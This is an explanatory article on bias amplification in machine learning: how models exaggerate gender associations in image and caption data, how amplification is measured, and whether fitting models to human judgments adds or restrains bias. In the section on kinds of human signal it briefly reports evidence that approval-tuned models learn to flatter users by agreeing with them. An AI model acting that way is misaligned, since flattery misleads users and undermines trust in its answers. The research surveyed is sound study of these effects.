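# Do human judgments add bias to machine learning models or restrain it? Bias amplification in data-driven and human-aligned models

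## What is being compared, and why does it look like a dilemma?

Bias amplification is the tendency of a machine learning model to associate a group of people with a label more strongly than its training data did. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model on photographs in which women were about 67% of the people cooking. The model identified the cook as a woman in 84% of the cooking scenes it labelled.

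A separate line of research tries to make models more like people. Researchers collect human judgments (what a picture shows, which two things are alike, which of two answers is better) and adjust a model until it fits them. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) illustrate a practical reason for doing this with a household robot whose owner penalises it for stealing candy. If the robot's measure of which actions are alike resembles the owner's, one penalty will also steer it away from worse actions it has not yet tried. In their experiments, learning programs that started with a more human-like measure of similarity learned people's moral ratings better and chose fewer immoral actions while learning.

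Put the two lines of research side by side and a worry appears:

1. People hold biases, stereotypes about gender and ethnicity among them.
2. A model fitted to people's judgments will copy those biases.
3. So a designer must choose between a human-like model and an unbiased one.

Two papers defend these premises. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people say they want accurate answers but, when judging individual answers, reward the ones that agree with what they already believe, so a model tuned on those rewards learns their misconceptions. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, use survey statistics to argue that the people who supply judgments are a self-selected sample, and that some of them tend to agree with whatever they read or to pick the first item on a list. Collecting more answers of the same kind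 does not remove those errors.

That conclusion follows only if a model that was never fitted to human judgments would be unbiased, or at least less biased, and this premise usually goes unstated. Neither of these papers recommends relying on data alone. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train for competence within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Rodemann and colleagues prefer principles written down in advance, with corrections based on observed behaviour once a system is in use.

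The reply to the dilemma challenges that unstated premise, because models pick up human bias from ordinary data even when no one adds human judgments. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) summarises an early case, in which Caliskan and colleagues (2017) studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. They found that embeddings learned from large public collections of text reproduce the biases that a standard psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, finds in people. The same happens with images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues of 43 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. For each of 34 impressions that people form from faces, Wolfe and colleagues ranked 1,004 face images by the model's associations and by average human ratings, then correlated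 the two rankings. The versions with more training data came closer to the human pattern on the subtler, more subjective impressions, although no one had added a human signal to make them do so.

If a model trained on data alone can exaggerate the bias in that data, as the cooking model did, human judgment might reduce the exaggeration. A person who looks at a photograph of a man at a stove can usually see that he is a man.

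This reply claims that the data-driven model is biased and that human judgment restrains that bias, and each claim needs its own evidence. Two biased sources can reinforce each other as easily as they can cancel out. If the people making the judgments also expect women to be at stoves, their judgments could push the 84% higher.

### Three things called "bias"

Some of this disagreement is about what "bias" means. The word is used in at least three senses, and *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) criticizes many authors for never defining it.

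A *statistical skew* is a systematic gap between an estimate and the thing it estimates. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, mention a New Zealand passport system that rejected an Asian man's photograph on the ground that his eyes were closed, possibly because its training set held too few pictures of Asian men. A *socially harmful association* is a link between a group and some trait or treatment that people regard as unfair; *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2023) defines social bias in roughly these terms and ties it to protected attributes such as gender, race and age. An *inductive bias* is a learner's built-in preference for some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one, because infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points and most of them are useless for predicting the next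 point. A program that only considers straight lines has a strong inductive bias, and it will never learn a curve, however much data it gets. (*Why we need biased AI* (2022) divides the territory a little differently and counts human cognitive biases as a kind of their own. Those enter the dilemma through its first premise.)

Arguments go wrong when they start with one of these meanings and finish with another.

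A test for statistical skew can miss harm. A bank might train a model on its past loan decisions, find that the model departs from those decisions equally often for men and for women, and declare it unbiased. In symbols, the bank's test is P(Ŷ ≠ y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ ≠ y | A = 1), where Ŷ is the model's decision, A is the applicant's gender and y is what the loan officer decided. If the officers had been turning women down unfairly, a model that copied every decision would still satisfy the equation. As Hellström and colleagues point out, the equation shows only that the model is no more and no less biased than the world that produced y.

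The slogan "algorithms cannot be biased" conflates the learner's starting assumptions with the associations it later acquires. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) combines it with another slogan popular in the field, that people are algorithms. It follows that people cannot be biased, which is absurd, so at least one of the slogans must be wrong. The paper revises the first to say that a general learning algorithm has no *societal* bias *before it is trained on any data*. That may well be true, but a designer can learn nothing from it about the trained model.

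Adding inductive bias to a model can remove skew or produce a great deal of it, depending on whether the added preference is correct. The confusion that matters most for the dilemma is between these two senses of bias, which leads people to conclude that human judgments make a model more skewed because they add inductive bias. An appendix to *How to Shift Bias* shows with arithmetic why this doesn't follow. Suppose a learner guesses some yes-or-no property, and s, between 0 and 1, is the strength of its built-in preference for one answer. With no preference, its average guess misses the truth by a small amount p. If it prefers the right answer, the miss is (1 − s)p. If it prefers the wrong one, the miss is (1 − s)p + s. When p is 0.1 and the preference is half-strength, the miss is 0.05 if the preference is right and 0.55 if it is wrong. At full strength, the miss is 0 or 1.

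*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) argues that human-like models gain a useful inductive bias, but only to the extent that people represent the world accurately. Designers can also deliberately use inductive bias to reduce social bias. In an example from Hellström and colleagues, the learner may not choose any function whose error rates differ between groups. This restriction increases inductive bias because it leaves fewer functions to choose from, and it also limits how much the learner can discriminate.

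The dilemma is about harmful associations. Bias amplification involves two of the meanings of bias, because researchers measure it as a skew, the gap between a rate in the predictions and a rate in the data, but care about it because some of the associations do harm. The same kind of skew would cause little concern if a model predicted forks beside knives more often than they appear together in its training pictures.

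### Representations, and the odd one out

An image model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that picture. Pictures with similar lists lie close together, and later tasks, such as naming objects or finding related images, depend on these distances. Researchers can therefore ask whether a model's arrangement of pictures resembles how people mentally organize them. They cannot observe the mental arrangement directly, so they ask people to judge how similar pictures are. These answers are called *similarity judgments*.

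A common way to do this is to show someone three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. If the pictures are of a lizard, a dog and a fern, most people will presumably pick the fern, which means they judge the lizard and the dog to be the most similar pair. The same question can be put to the model. The similarity of two pictures is the sum of the products of their lists' matching entries. Suppose the totals are 2 for lizard and fern, 1 for lizard and dog, and 0 for dog and fern. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual formula for turning these totals into probabilities. It gives the lizard and the fern a probability of e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), about 0.67, of being the matching pair, which makes the dog the odd one out.

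Those totals are invented, but the mistake is real. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that a standard image classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they shared texture, colour or background.

*Representational alignment* is the degree to which a model's similarities match those that people report. One measure of it is the share of triplets on which the model and people agree, which would be a third if the model guessed. On triplets drawn from broadly different categories, the same classifier agreed with people 36% of the time, while the people in the study agreed with one another about 62% of the time. The classifier therefore had a lot of room to improve, though it couldn't be expected to get close to 100%.

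Other researchers have people rate pairs on a scale or arrange many items at once. None of these methods has a single correct answer to recover. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the old finding that judgments of similarity shift with context. If a crocodile replaces the fern, the dog becomes the odd one out, even though the dog and the lizard haven't changed.

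Both the dilemma and the reply to it arise because people can answer the same odd-one-out task in different ways. Suppose people see a woman at a stove, a man at a stove and a woman at a desk. Those who go by activity will pick the woman at the desk as the odd one out, while those who go by gender will pick the man. Gender should count for less in the layout of a model fitted to the first kind of answer, and for more if the model is fitted to the second.

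Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues say that aligned representations do not guarantee aligned outputs, and that outputs can agree even when the representations behind them differ. They also warn that the choice of which people to align with may introduce its own biases.

### Labels, similarities and preferences

"Human judgment" covers at least three kinds of signal, which the literature often fails to distinguish. Rodemann and colleagues, for instance, define alignment as any process that changes a model while taking into account its distance from some target, and call it empirical when the target is observed human behaviour. An odd-one-out choice and a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer both fit that definition, though they affect a model differently.

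*Labels* identify what is in a picture or what the right decision is, so they determine which answers count as correct in training. Researchers usually test a model against labels from the same source, so the labels also determine which errors the test can detect. Annotators can pass on prejudice this way, although Hellström and colleagues observe that they can equally pass on "kindness", by approving loans for a disadvantaged group more often than the rules would. The cooking model was already trained on labels of this kind, since annotators had judged the genders in its training data from the photographs.

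*Similarity and attention judgments* do not change which answer counts as correct. A similarity judgment affects how the model arranges its representations. An attention judgment marks the part of a picture that a person would go by, and affects which evidence the model uses. Suppose every snowmobile in a training set sits on snow. The snow then predicts the label well, so a model may come to rely on it. A feature that predicts the label without being what the label is about is called a *shortcut*. More labels of the same kind will not help, because they are all correct, but a person pointing at the snowmobile itself might.

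*Preferences* are judgments about finished outputs. Someone sees two answers, or two generated videos, and picks the better one. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these picks, and then tune the first model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This changes which of its possible outputs the first model tends to produce, but may not change much else about it. Wynn and colleagues cite the concern that such methods make openly objectionable outputs less common but leave internal biases in place, to resurface later. A preference is also less specific than a label, because one pick may reflect a view about accuracy, looks, politeness or flattery, and the training process cannot distinguish between them.

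Evidence about one of these signals therefore does not automatically apply to the others. Kazeev and Phan's best evidence is that models tuned for approval learn to flatter their users by agreeing with them. That is a real problem for preferences, but a volunteer who picks the fern out of a triplet is not rewarding anyone for agreeing with her.

### With and without

To find out whether a human signal adds bias or restrains it, we need to compare two versions of the same model that differ only in whether they received the signal, and score both on the same measure. For the cooking model, both versions would be run on the same test photographs. If the figure of 84% fell to 75% in the version with human judgments, the judgments restrained bias, whereas a rise to 90% would mean they added to it. A comparison with another company's model could not isolate the effect of the judgments, because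 that model's data and design would also differ.

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) compares video-generation models before and after tuning. On its measure of gender bias, two models' average scores were 0.04 and 0.0725 higher after tuning. This is evidence against preference tuning, at least for those systems. But the model with the larger increase was tuned using two video–text matching models as well as a preference scorer, so human preferences may not account for all of that increase.

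A third version of the model, tuned in the same way but on judgments that did not come from people, helps with that difficulty. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) includes such a check in a study of how well language models reproduce the survey answers of people in different countries. Preference tuning did not systematically improve accuracy or how evenly the models served the countries. Models tuned on preferences from human annotators stayed closer to real survey answers than models tuned on preferences from GPT. The models tuned on human preferences often served the countries more evenly too, but not in every setting.

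## How is bias amplification defined and measured?

Researchers can measure the gap between a model's predictions and its training data in several reasonable ways, which sometimes give different results. On one widely used set of photographs, the average amplification almost disappears after a small adjustment to the model's gender predictions.

### The original measure

Zhao and colleagues used two collections of photographs. In imSitu, each photograph is labeled with a verb for the activity and nouns for the roles in it, including the agent, the person doing the activity. After dropping verbs that rarely involve people, such as "wagging", they had 212 verbs and roughly 60,000 images. The other collection, MS-COCO (COCO), lists the objects in each picture but has no gender labels, so they took gender from each picture's five captions. If any caption used the word "man", the picture counted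 as showing a man, and likewise for "woman". They discarded pictures whose captions mentioned both, and kept 66 objects that often appear with people.

For a label o (a verb or an object) and a gender g, their bias score is

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ_g′ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of pictures with both. For cooking and women, this is just the women's share of the cooks. An even split gives 0.5, and a label counts as biased towards a gender if its score in the training data is higher than that. Mean amplification is then

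(1/|O|) Σ_g Σ_o [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], over the pairs with b\*(o, g) > 1/|G|

Here b\* is the score in the training data, b̃ is the score in the model's predictions on new pictures, |O| is the number of labels and |G| is the number of genders. Cooking contributes 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. Computing the measure doesn't require the correct answers for the new pictures, but they must contain the same mix of people and activities as the training pictures.

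The paper's abstract describes the cooking example with different numbers, which have caused some confusion. It gives 33% for the training set and 68% for the trained model, and both figures are gaps between the women's and men's shares of the cooks. In the training set, about 67% of the cooks were women and 33% were men, a gap of roughly 34 points. In the predictions, the split was 84% to 16%, a gap of 68 points. There were therefore twice as many women as men among the cooks in the training set, and more than five times as many in the predictions. The abstract's 33% is especially easy to misread because it is also the men's share in the training set. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) repeats the two figures without explaining them, and a reader could easily take them for the women's share before and after training.

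Both collections were heavily skewed. Almost 47% of the imSitu verbs had a score of at least 0.7 for one gender. On pictures the model had not trained on, mean amplification was 0.050 across all imSitu verbs and 0.072 across those with a training score above 0.7. For COCO objects, the corresponding figures were 0.036 and 0.081. Some individual changes were much larger. From the training data to the predictions, men's share fell from 40% to 12% of the people serving and rose from 88% to 100% of the people tuning something. But only 45.75% of the verbs showed any amplification, so the positive average comes from large increases in a minority of verbs.

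### Forcing the predictions back into line

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a remedy. It leaves the trained model as it is and changes how the final predictions are picked from the model's scores:

1. For each verb, take the men's share of the agents in the training data as a target, and allow a margin of 0.05 on either side. For cooking, men should make up between 28% and 38% of the predicted cooks.
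2. Have the model score the possible outputs for every test picture, and pick the highest-scoring output for each, as usual.
3. Work out the men's share for each verb across the whole test set. If a verb falls outside its margin, raise a penalty on the outputs that push it there.
4. Subtract the penalties from the scores, pick again, and repeat until every verb is within its margin or 100 rounds have passed.

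The penalty for a given verb and gender is the same in every picture, so the predictions that flip are those where the model's scores for "man" and "woman" were close. If the model gives "woman" a much higher score for a cook, that prediction doesn't change. The procedure never uses the true labels of the test pictures.

On the test images, mean amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for imSitu and from 0.040 to 0.021 for COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, 102 verbs were still outside the margin, down from 149. The share of men among predicted cooks rose from 16% to 20%, still short of the 28% that the margin required.

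### Ovens and keyboards

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, went back to the published COCO predictions and found three faults in the measure.

The original measure ignores how common each group is overall. Men appear in 56% of the COCO pictures with an oven, which is over half, so the measure treats ovens as biased towards men. But COCO has about two and a half times as many men as women. If ovens had no connection with gender, men would appear in about 71% of the oven pictures, so ovens are in fact associated with women. The trained model strengthened this association. In its predictions, men's share of the oven pictures was 10 points lower than in the training data, which the measure scored as −0.10, a reduction in bias.

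It also merges two different errors. With keyboards, the men's share rose from 0.70 in training to 0.83 in the predictions. The model could be predicting keyboards that aren't there when a picture shows a man, or misclassifying women at keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two errors separately. Among pictures of men, the model predicted a keyboard less often than one was present (0.20% against 0.32%). Among pictures with a keyboard, it predicted a man 78% of the time, when the true figure was 70%. The amplification came from the gender predictions, so changing the object detector would not have addressed it.

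The remaining fault is that the measure adds up only the pairs in which a group is over-represented. In one of their examples, if we call the task cooking, 40 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men are cooking. One model gets every woman right and labels no man as cooking. Women make up 80% of the actual cooks but 100% of its predicted cooks, so it scores 0.2. Another model gets every man right and labels every woman as cooking. Women make up 50 of its 60 predicted cooks, or 83.3%, so it scores 0.033. Each model made ten mistakes, all in the stereotyped direction, but the first model's score is six times the second's. With three groups, the score can be zero even when a model labels nobody in one group as cooking and everybody in another.

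### Splitting amplification by direction

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement treats the two kinds of error separately. *Attribute-to-task* amplification means that the person's group sways the predicted activity or object. *Task-to-attribute* amplification means that the activity or object sways the predicted group. For groups a and tasks t, the formula is

BiasAmp = (1 / |A||T|) Σ_a,t [ y_at Δ_at + (1 − y_at)(−Δ_at) ]

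where |A| and |T| are the numbers of groups and tasks. The switch y_at is 1 if the group and the task occur together in the training data more often than chance would produce, that is, if P(a, t) > P(a)P(t). Otherwise it is 0. This takes care of the ovens. The change Δ_at depends on the direction:

- attribute to task: P(model predicts t | person is in a) − P(t | a)
- task to attribute: P(model predicts a | picture shows t) − P(a | t)

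When a group and a task are negatively linked, the formula reverses the sign of the change, so making the link more negative also counts as amplification.

Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the problem with a small dataset of 80 pictures, in which 30 of the 40 women and 10 of the 40 men are painting. Women are painting in 30 of the 80 pictures, or 0.375. If gender and painting were independent, that share would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so y is 1 for women and 0 for men. If a model labels 90% of the women and 25% of the men as painting, when the true rates are 75% and 25%, the changes are 0.15 and 0, and attribute-to-task amplification is (0.15 + 0)/2 = 0.075. If the model labelled only 15% of the men as painting, their change of −0.10 would count as +0.10, because y is 0 for men, and the score would rise to 0.125. If it labelled 90% of the women and 40% of the men as painting, the score would be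 (0.15 − 0.15)/2 = 0, because the model overpredicts painting equally for both groups and the gap between them stays at 50 percentage points, as in the data.

The same paper tested whether the two directions can change differently by training models on COCO pictures with the people covered up. With the person hidden, a model must predict gender mostly from the surrounding objects. Task-to-attribute amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049, while attribute-to-task amplification fell from about zero to −0.005. The original measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which looks like a general increase in bias. The drawback of the new measure is that it needs correct labels for the test pictures, which the original did not.

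### How much of the original result survives?

Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the COCO pictures, when men were in 71.2% of them. They moved the threshold at which the model answers "man" until the predicted and actual shares matched on a separate set of pictures, and then recomputed the original measure on the test set. Amplification dropped from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the constraint method had only reduced it to 0.021.

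A model that answers "man" slightly too often will do so whether the image shows a spoon, skis or a keyboard. Since the original measure classed 86.6% of COCO objects as biased towards men, nearly all of this general tendency counts as amplification. Most of the 0.040 average for COCO therefore doesn't seem to reflect a stronger link between men and particular objects.

The result doesn't disprove amplification. The score of 0.001 is an average, so rises for some objects can cancel falls for others, and it comes from the same measure that gave the wrong direction for ovens. Wang and Russakovsky set thresholds the same way in their later experiments, and their own COCO model still had a task-to-attribute amplification of 0.027 ± 0.013, though its attribute-to-task amplification, 0.0009 ± 0.0017, was indistinguishable from zero. The threshold adjustment behind the 0.001 score also applied only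 to COCO. A general tilt towards men can't explain the cooking or serving results in imSitu, where men outnumber women but the predictions moved towards women.

A later test supports this. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2023) trained a newer network on both collections, with a somewhat different selection of labels. On the original measure, the network scored −0.006 for COCO and 0.025 for imSitu. Applying the constraint method changed the imSitu score to −0.014 but moved the COCO score to 0.038, further from zero than without the remedy. The loss of accuracy was not negligible this time, as average precision on imSitu fell from 67.1 to 54.7. The original finding is therefore better supported for activities (imSitu) than for objects (COCO), and the original remedy is not well supported for either.

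### Combinations of labels

All of these calculations use one label at a time. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang point out that 78.8% of COCO images have more than one label, and that a combination of labels can be skewed differently from each label alone. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" are each skewed towards men, but images with both labels are skewed towards women, because the men are mostly unloading packages outside and the women are unloading laundry or dishes. A model can learn the combination without a single-label measure detecting it.

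To show this, they altered a standard set of handwritten digit images. They split the digits into two arbitrary groups and turned corner pixels white, so that each white pixel appeared equally often in both groups but some pairs appeared more often in one. One pair went with one of the groups 80% of the time in training and 92% in the predictions. The single-label measures were all zero.

Their own measure averages the changes over all combinations of labels that occur in both the training and test data. It uses the absolute size of each change, so increases and decreases no longer cancel out. On a version of imSitu in which they had balanced gender for each label, single-label task-to-attribute amplification was 0.007 with signed changes and 0.119 with absolute ones.

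It would be easy to read the larger figure as the true amount of bias, but absolute values have a drawback of their own.

In absolute figures, a model that weakens a stereotype scores as badly as one that strengthens it by the same amount. Random error also affects the score, especially for rare combinations, because one or two mistakes can greatly change the gender ratio of a combination that appears in only a handful of pictures. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang recommend reporting both signed and absolute figures.

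### Guessing gender from the answers

A different approach asks how much the model's answers give away. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, trained a small network to guess whether a picture contained a man or a woman from its list of labels alone, without the picture. They call its success rate *leakage*. If the labels say "plate", for example, "woman" is the better guess in COCO. They then trained a second guesser on the outputs of an object-recognition model. Amplification is the difference in success rates:

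Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

Here λ_M is the leakage from the model's outputs, λ_D is the leakage from the true labels, and a is accuracy. A model's mistakes make gender harder to infer from its outputs, so comparing those outputs with perfect labels would be unfair. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the model's outputs.

This method works even for a model that never predicts gender, and also on balanced data. Wang and colleagues removed pictures from both collections until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women, then retrained. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

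| Training data | True labels | True labels, with errors added | Model outputs | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, as collected | 67.72% | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15% | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 points |
| imSitu, as collected | 68.26% | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99% | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 points |

Balancing the data removed most of the leakage from the labels but did not reduce the amplification. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models pick up unlabelled features, such as children in the kitchen.

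Part of these gaps may come from the two guessers' different inputs. The guesser for the dataset used yes-or-no labels, while the guesser for the model used the model's raw scores, which contain a graded number for every label and can hold traces of gender that never affect a final answer. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) reports leakage amplification values below 0.003 for another network on a balanced COCO subset of the same size, although the two papers may have scored the guesser on different scales.

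Tokas and colleagues wanted a measure that handles balanced data, as leakage does, and also separates the two directions. The counting measures fail on perfectly balanced data. No label passes the original measure's cut-off of one half, so it has nothing to add up. The directional formula finds no over-represented pair, so it gives both genders the same sign, and a ten-point shift towards women cancels the matching ten-point shift away from men.

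Their measure, directional predictability amplification (DPA), also relies on guessers. For the attribute-to-task direction, one guesser predicts the true task from the person's gender, and another predicts the *model's* answer from the person's gender. If Ψ_D and Ψ_M are their success scores, then

DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by the sum gives the same increase a higher score when the data had little bias. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives about 0.03, while a rise from 0 to 0.05 gives 1. A rise from 0 to 0.001 also gives 1, so a high score on nearly unbiased data may describe a very small effect.

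Tokas and colleagues tested DPA by hiding more and more of the person in COCO pictures. On the balanced pictures, the share of the network's gender prediction that came from outside the person rose from 46% to 49%. DPA rose from 0.023 to 0.104, while the directional formula stayed at zero. They also ranked nine networks trained on balanced imSitu pictures by how strongly gender influenced the predicted activity, and ranking them by DPA gave the same order. DPA's inventors ran these tests themselves, but the results support using it on balanced data.

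DPA isn't always the better choice, as Tokas and colleagues acknowledge with a hiring example. If 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 50 of the men and 25 of the women, both groups have a 25% chance of being hired. The directional formula treats these data as unbiased, but DPA treats them as biased because the four counts (men and women, hired and not hired) are unequal. DPA also gives only one total for each direction, so a designer cannot use it to find out whether the problem is with cooking or with gardening.

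### Whole sentences

Captions are harder to score because the bias may lie anywhere in the sentence. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, observe that counting words would treat "cooking" and "making dinner" as different activities, and would treat "a man is cooking" and "a man is not cooking" as describing the same activity.

Hirota and colleagues adapted leakage to measure bias amplification in captions. They blank out words such as "woman" and "he", then train a classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption. Each correct guess counts in proportion to the classifier's confidence. They do this for human-written captions and again for the model's captions, and the difference between the two results is the amplification score, LIC. People use a richer vocabulary than captioning models do, which gives the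 classifier more clues, so the method first replaces any word in the human captions that the model never uses.

The choice of measure can determine whether a model appears to reduce bias or amplify it. An earlier team built Equalizer to make captioning models base words like "man" and "woman" on the person in the picture rather than the surroundings. It helps when the measure is whether the gender word is correct, but Hirota and colleagues found that it amplifies gender bias when the measure covers the whole caption. Wang and Russakovsky had noticed the same pattern in individual captions. In one, the original model described a man selling bananas at a market. Equalizer correctly changed the man to a woman but wrongly added a red dress and an umbrella. The correction reduced task-to-attribute amplification, while the additions increased attribute-to-task amplification.

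### Current vision-language models

Most recent work on models that combine images and text does not measure amplification in this strict sense. Doing so requires counts of groups and labels in the training data, which loosely curated internet collections do not come with.

*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) uses one substitute. It compares the model's representations of faces, grouped by perceived gender, with its representations of short neutral statements about jobs and activities, and records whether each statement lies closer to the men's faces or the women's. It also shuffles the gender labels to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance. This method measures an association in the model, but not whether that association is stronger or weaker than the one in the training data.

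*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) examines bias that comes from the examples in a prompt, which older measures were not designed to capture. Users of vision-language models often include a few examples, such as pictures with captions, for the model to imitate. Across six models, examples showing one gender shifted the model's bias towards that gender, mainly by making it worse at describing the other. The shift appeared in captions and pronoun choice but not in answers to questions about a picture, and the usual scores for caption quality did not reflect it. Choosing examples that resembled the new picture did not help, because they carried over the gender imbalance of the collection they came from. Replacing the example pictures with synthetic ones, while keeping their captions, reduced the bias. Because the study compares different prompts on the same model, an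 increase in bias cannot come from training.

### What a score of zero leaves out

A perfectly accurate model has zero amplification on any dataset. If the labels record human decisions, such a model can still be unfair, like the one that copied a bank's loan officers. Wang and Russakovsky found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had close to zero amplification at almost every risk threshold. But at all realistic thresholds, the two racial groups they compared had very different rates of false alarms, meaning people the tool classed as high-risk who did not reoffend.

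Labeling errors can also hide bias. Bhargava found COCO pictures in which nobody could tell the gender of a motorcyclist or snowboarder, but annotators had still written "man" or "woman", apparently choosing whichever was more likely in the setting. The original COCO study took its gender labels from those captions. If annotators guess "man" whenever they see a motorcycle, the training data already includes the stereotype in its counts, and a model that guesses the same way will show no amplification.

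Finally, the scores vary from one training run to the next. A network starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, which has little effect on accuracy but can have a large effect on amplification. Wang and Russakovsky trained three types of network on photographs of faces, five times each. The accuracy ranking stayed the same across runs, but the amplification scores overlapped too much to rank the networks. They also checked 48 fairness papers from leading conferences and found that 25 reported results without error bars. The same problem would affect any test of whether human judgments restrain bias. If the share of cooks labelled as women was 84% in one run without the judgments and 75% in one run with them, the difference might be due to the seed.

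## Why do models exaggerate the correlations they are trained on?

A model can learn a correlation exactly and still exaggerate it, because it usually has to give one answer for each picture. When the picture is unclear, the more common answer is more likely to be right.

### Guessing the likelier answer

Suppose that a share b of the cooks in a collection are women, with b above one half, and that nothing reveals the cook's gender in a share u of the pictures. The model gets every readable picture right. For the unreadable ones, all it has to go on is that most cooks are women, so if it always gives the likelier answer, it predicts "woman" every time. Women then make up

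(1 − u)b + u

of its predicted cooks, which is u(1 − b) more than their true share. With b = 0.67 and u = 0.5, the predicted share is 0.835. A model that guessed in proportion, answering "woman" for a random 67% of the unreadable pictures, would stay at 0.67.

Always answering "woman" is right for 67% of the unreadable pictures, while guessing in proportion is right for only about 56% (0.67² + 0.33²). A designer who wants the most accurate classifier will therefore choose the rule that amplifies the correlation. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a similar example with photographs of women who could be either doctors or nurses. If the training data contain twice as many nurses as doctors and the pictures don't show which job a woman has, the most accurate classifier labels all the women as nurses.

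The 0.835 is close to the 84% that Zhao and colleagues measured, but this is an illustration, not a fitted explanation of their result. The value of u is made up, and real pictures don't divide neatly into readable and unreadable.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, work out what happens when the evidence comes in degrees. In their model, the clues about each case follow bell curves, one for each class. Let p be the share of the commoner class and D the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The most accurate possible classifier over-predicts the commoner class by

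B = 1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p/(1 − p))/D

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If 75% of the cooks are women and the clues are good (D = 2), the classifier answers "woman" 78.6% of the time. If the clues are poor (D = 0.5), it does so almost 99% of the time. With an even split, there is no over-prediction, however poor the clues. On four public datasets that roughly fit these assumptions, a simple classifier over-predicted the commoner class by 2 to 12 percentage points.

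Leino and colleagues call this part of the bias unavoidable, meaning that any correction would make the classifier less accurate. A designer willing to give up some accuracy can still avoid it.

If forced choice were the whole explanation, the model's probabilities would show no amplification. A model that gives every unreadable cook a 67% chance of being a woman is right on average, and the exaggeration appears only when it turns each 67% into a definite answer. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, checked this on imSitu by adding up the model's probabilities instead of counting its top answers. Amplification averaged 0.097 in the top answers and 0.032 in the probabilities. (The first figure is about double the one Zhao and colleagues reported for imSitu, so the two numbers are best compared with each other.)

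Jia and colleagues then adjusted the probabilities until the gender shares for nearly all the activities were within 0.05 of those in the training data. Average amplification in the probabilities dropped to −0.005, but it was still 0.067 in the top answers. Forced choice therefore seems to account for most, but not all, of the exaggeration in this model's answers.

The cause of the skewed probabilities is less clear. As training went on, the model began to overfit, matching its training pictures too closely to do well on new ones, and its probabilities became more extreme. It might then give a cook a 90% chance of being a woman when the chance should be 67%. Jia and colleagues conjecture that overfitting is one of the main causes.

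### When the group is easier to see than the label

Researchers can't control how visible gender is in real photographs, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created two artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They took standard sets of small images and randomly sorted the object categories into a "positive" and a "negative" class. To form the groups, they inverted some of the images, like photographic negatives. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion is unrelated to what the object is, but it is very easy to detect, and here it predicts the class fairly well. They then measured attribute-to-task amplification, with inversion as the attribute and the class as the task.

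When inversion and class were unrelated, there was no amplification. When they were partly related, the networks consistently amplified the link, and amplification generally grew with the strength of the link until the link was almost perfect. The simple rule with readable and unreadable pictures does not predict this pattern, because u(1 − b) is largest when b is just above one half. The version with graded evidence fits the pattern better. With D = 2, the formula of Leino and colleagues gives an over-prediction of 1.6 points when p is 0.6, 3.6 points when p is 0.75, and 2.8 points when p is 0.95. The over-prediction is smaller at 0.6 because a weak tendency in the data rarely outweighs the evidence in the picture, and smaller at 0.95 because a nearly perfect tendency leaves little room for exaggeration.

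Amplification also changed a great deal during training. Early on, a network relied on the group, which was the easier clue, so it quickly became accurate on images that paired a class with its usual group and did very badly on the rest. Amplification then declined as the network learned to recognise the objects, although it rose slightly towards the end.

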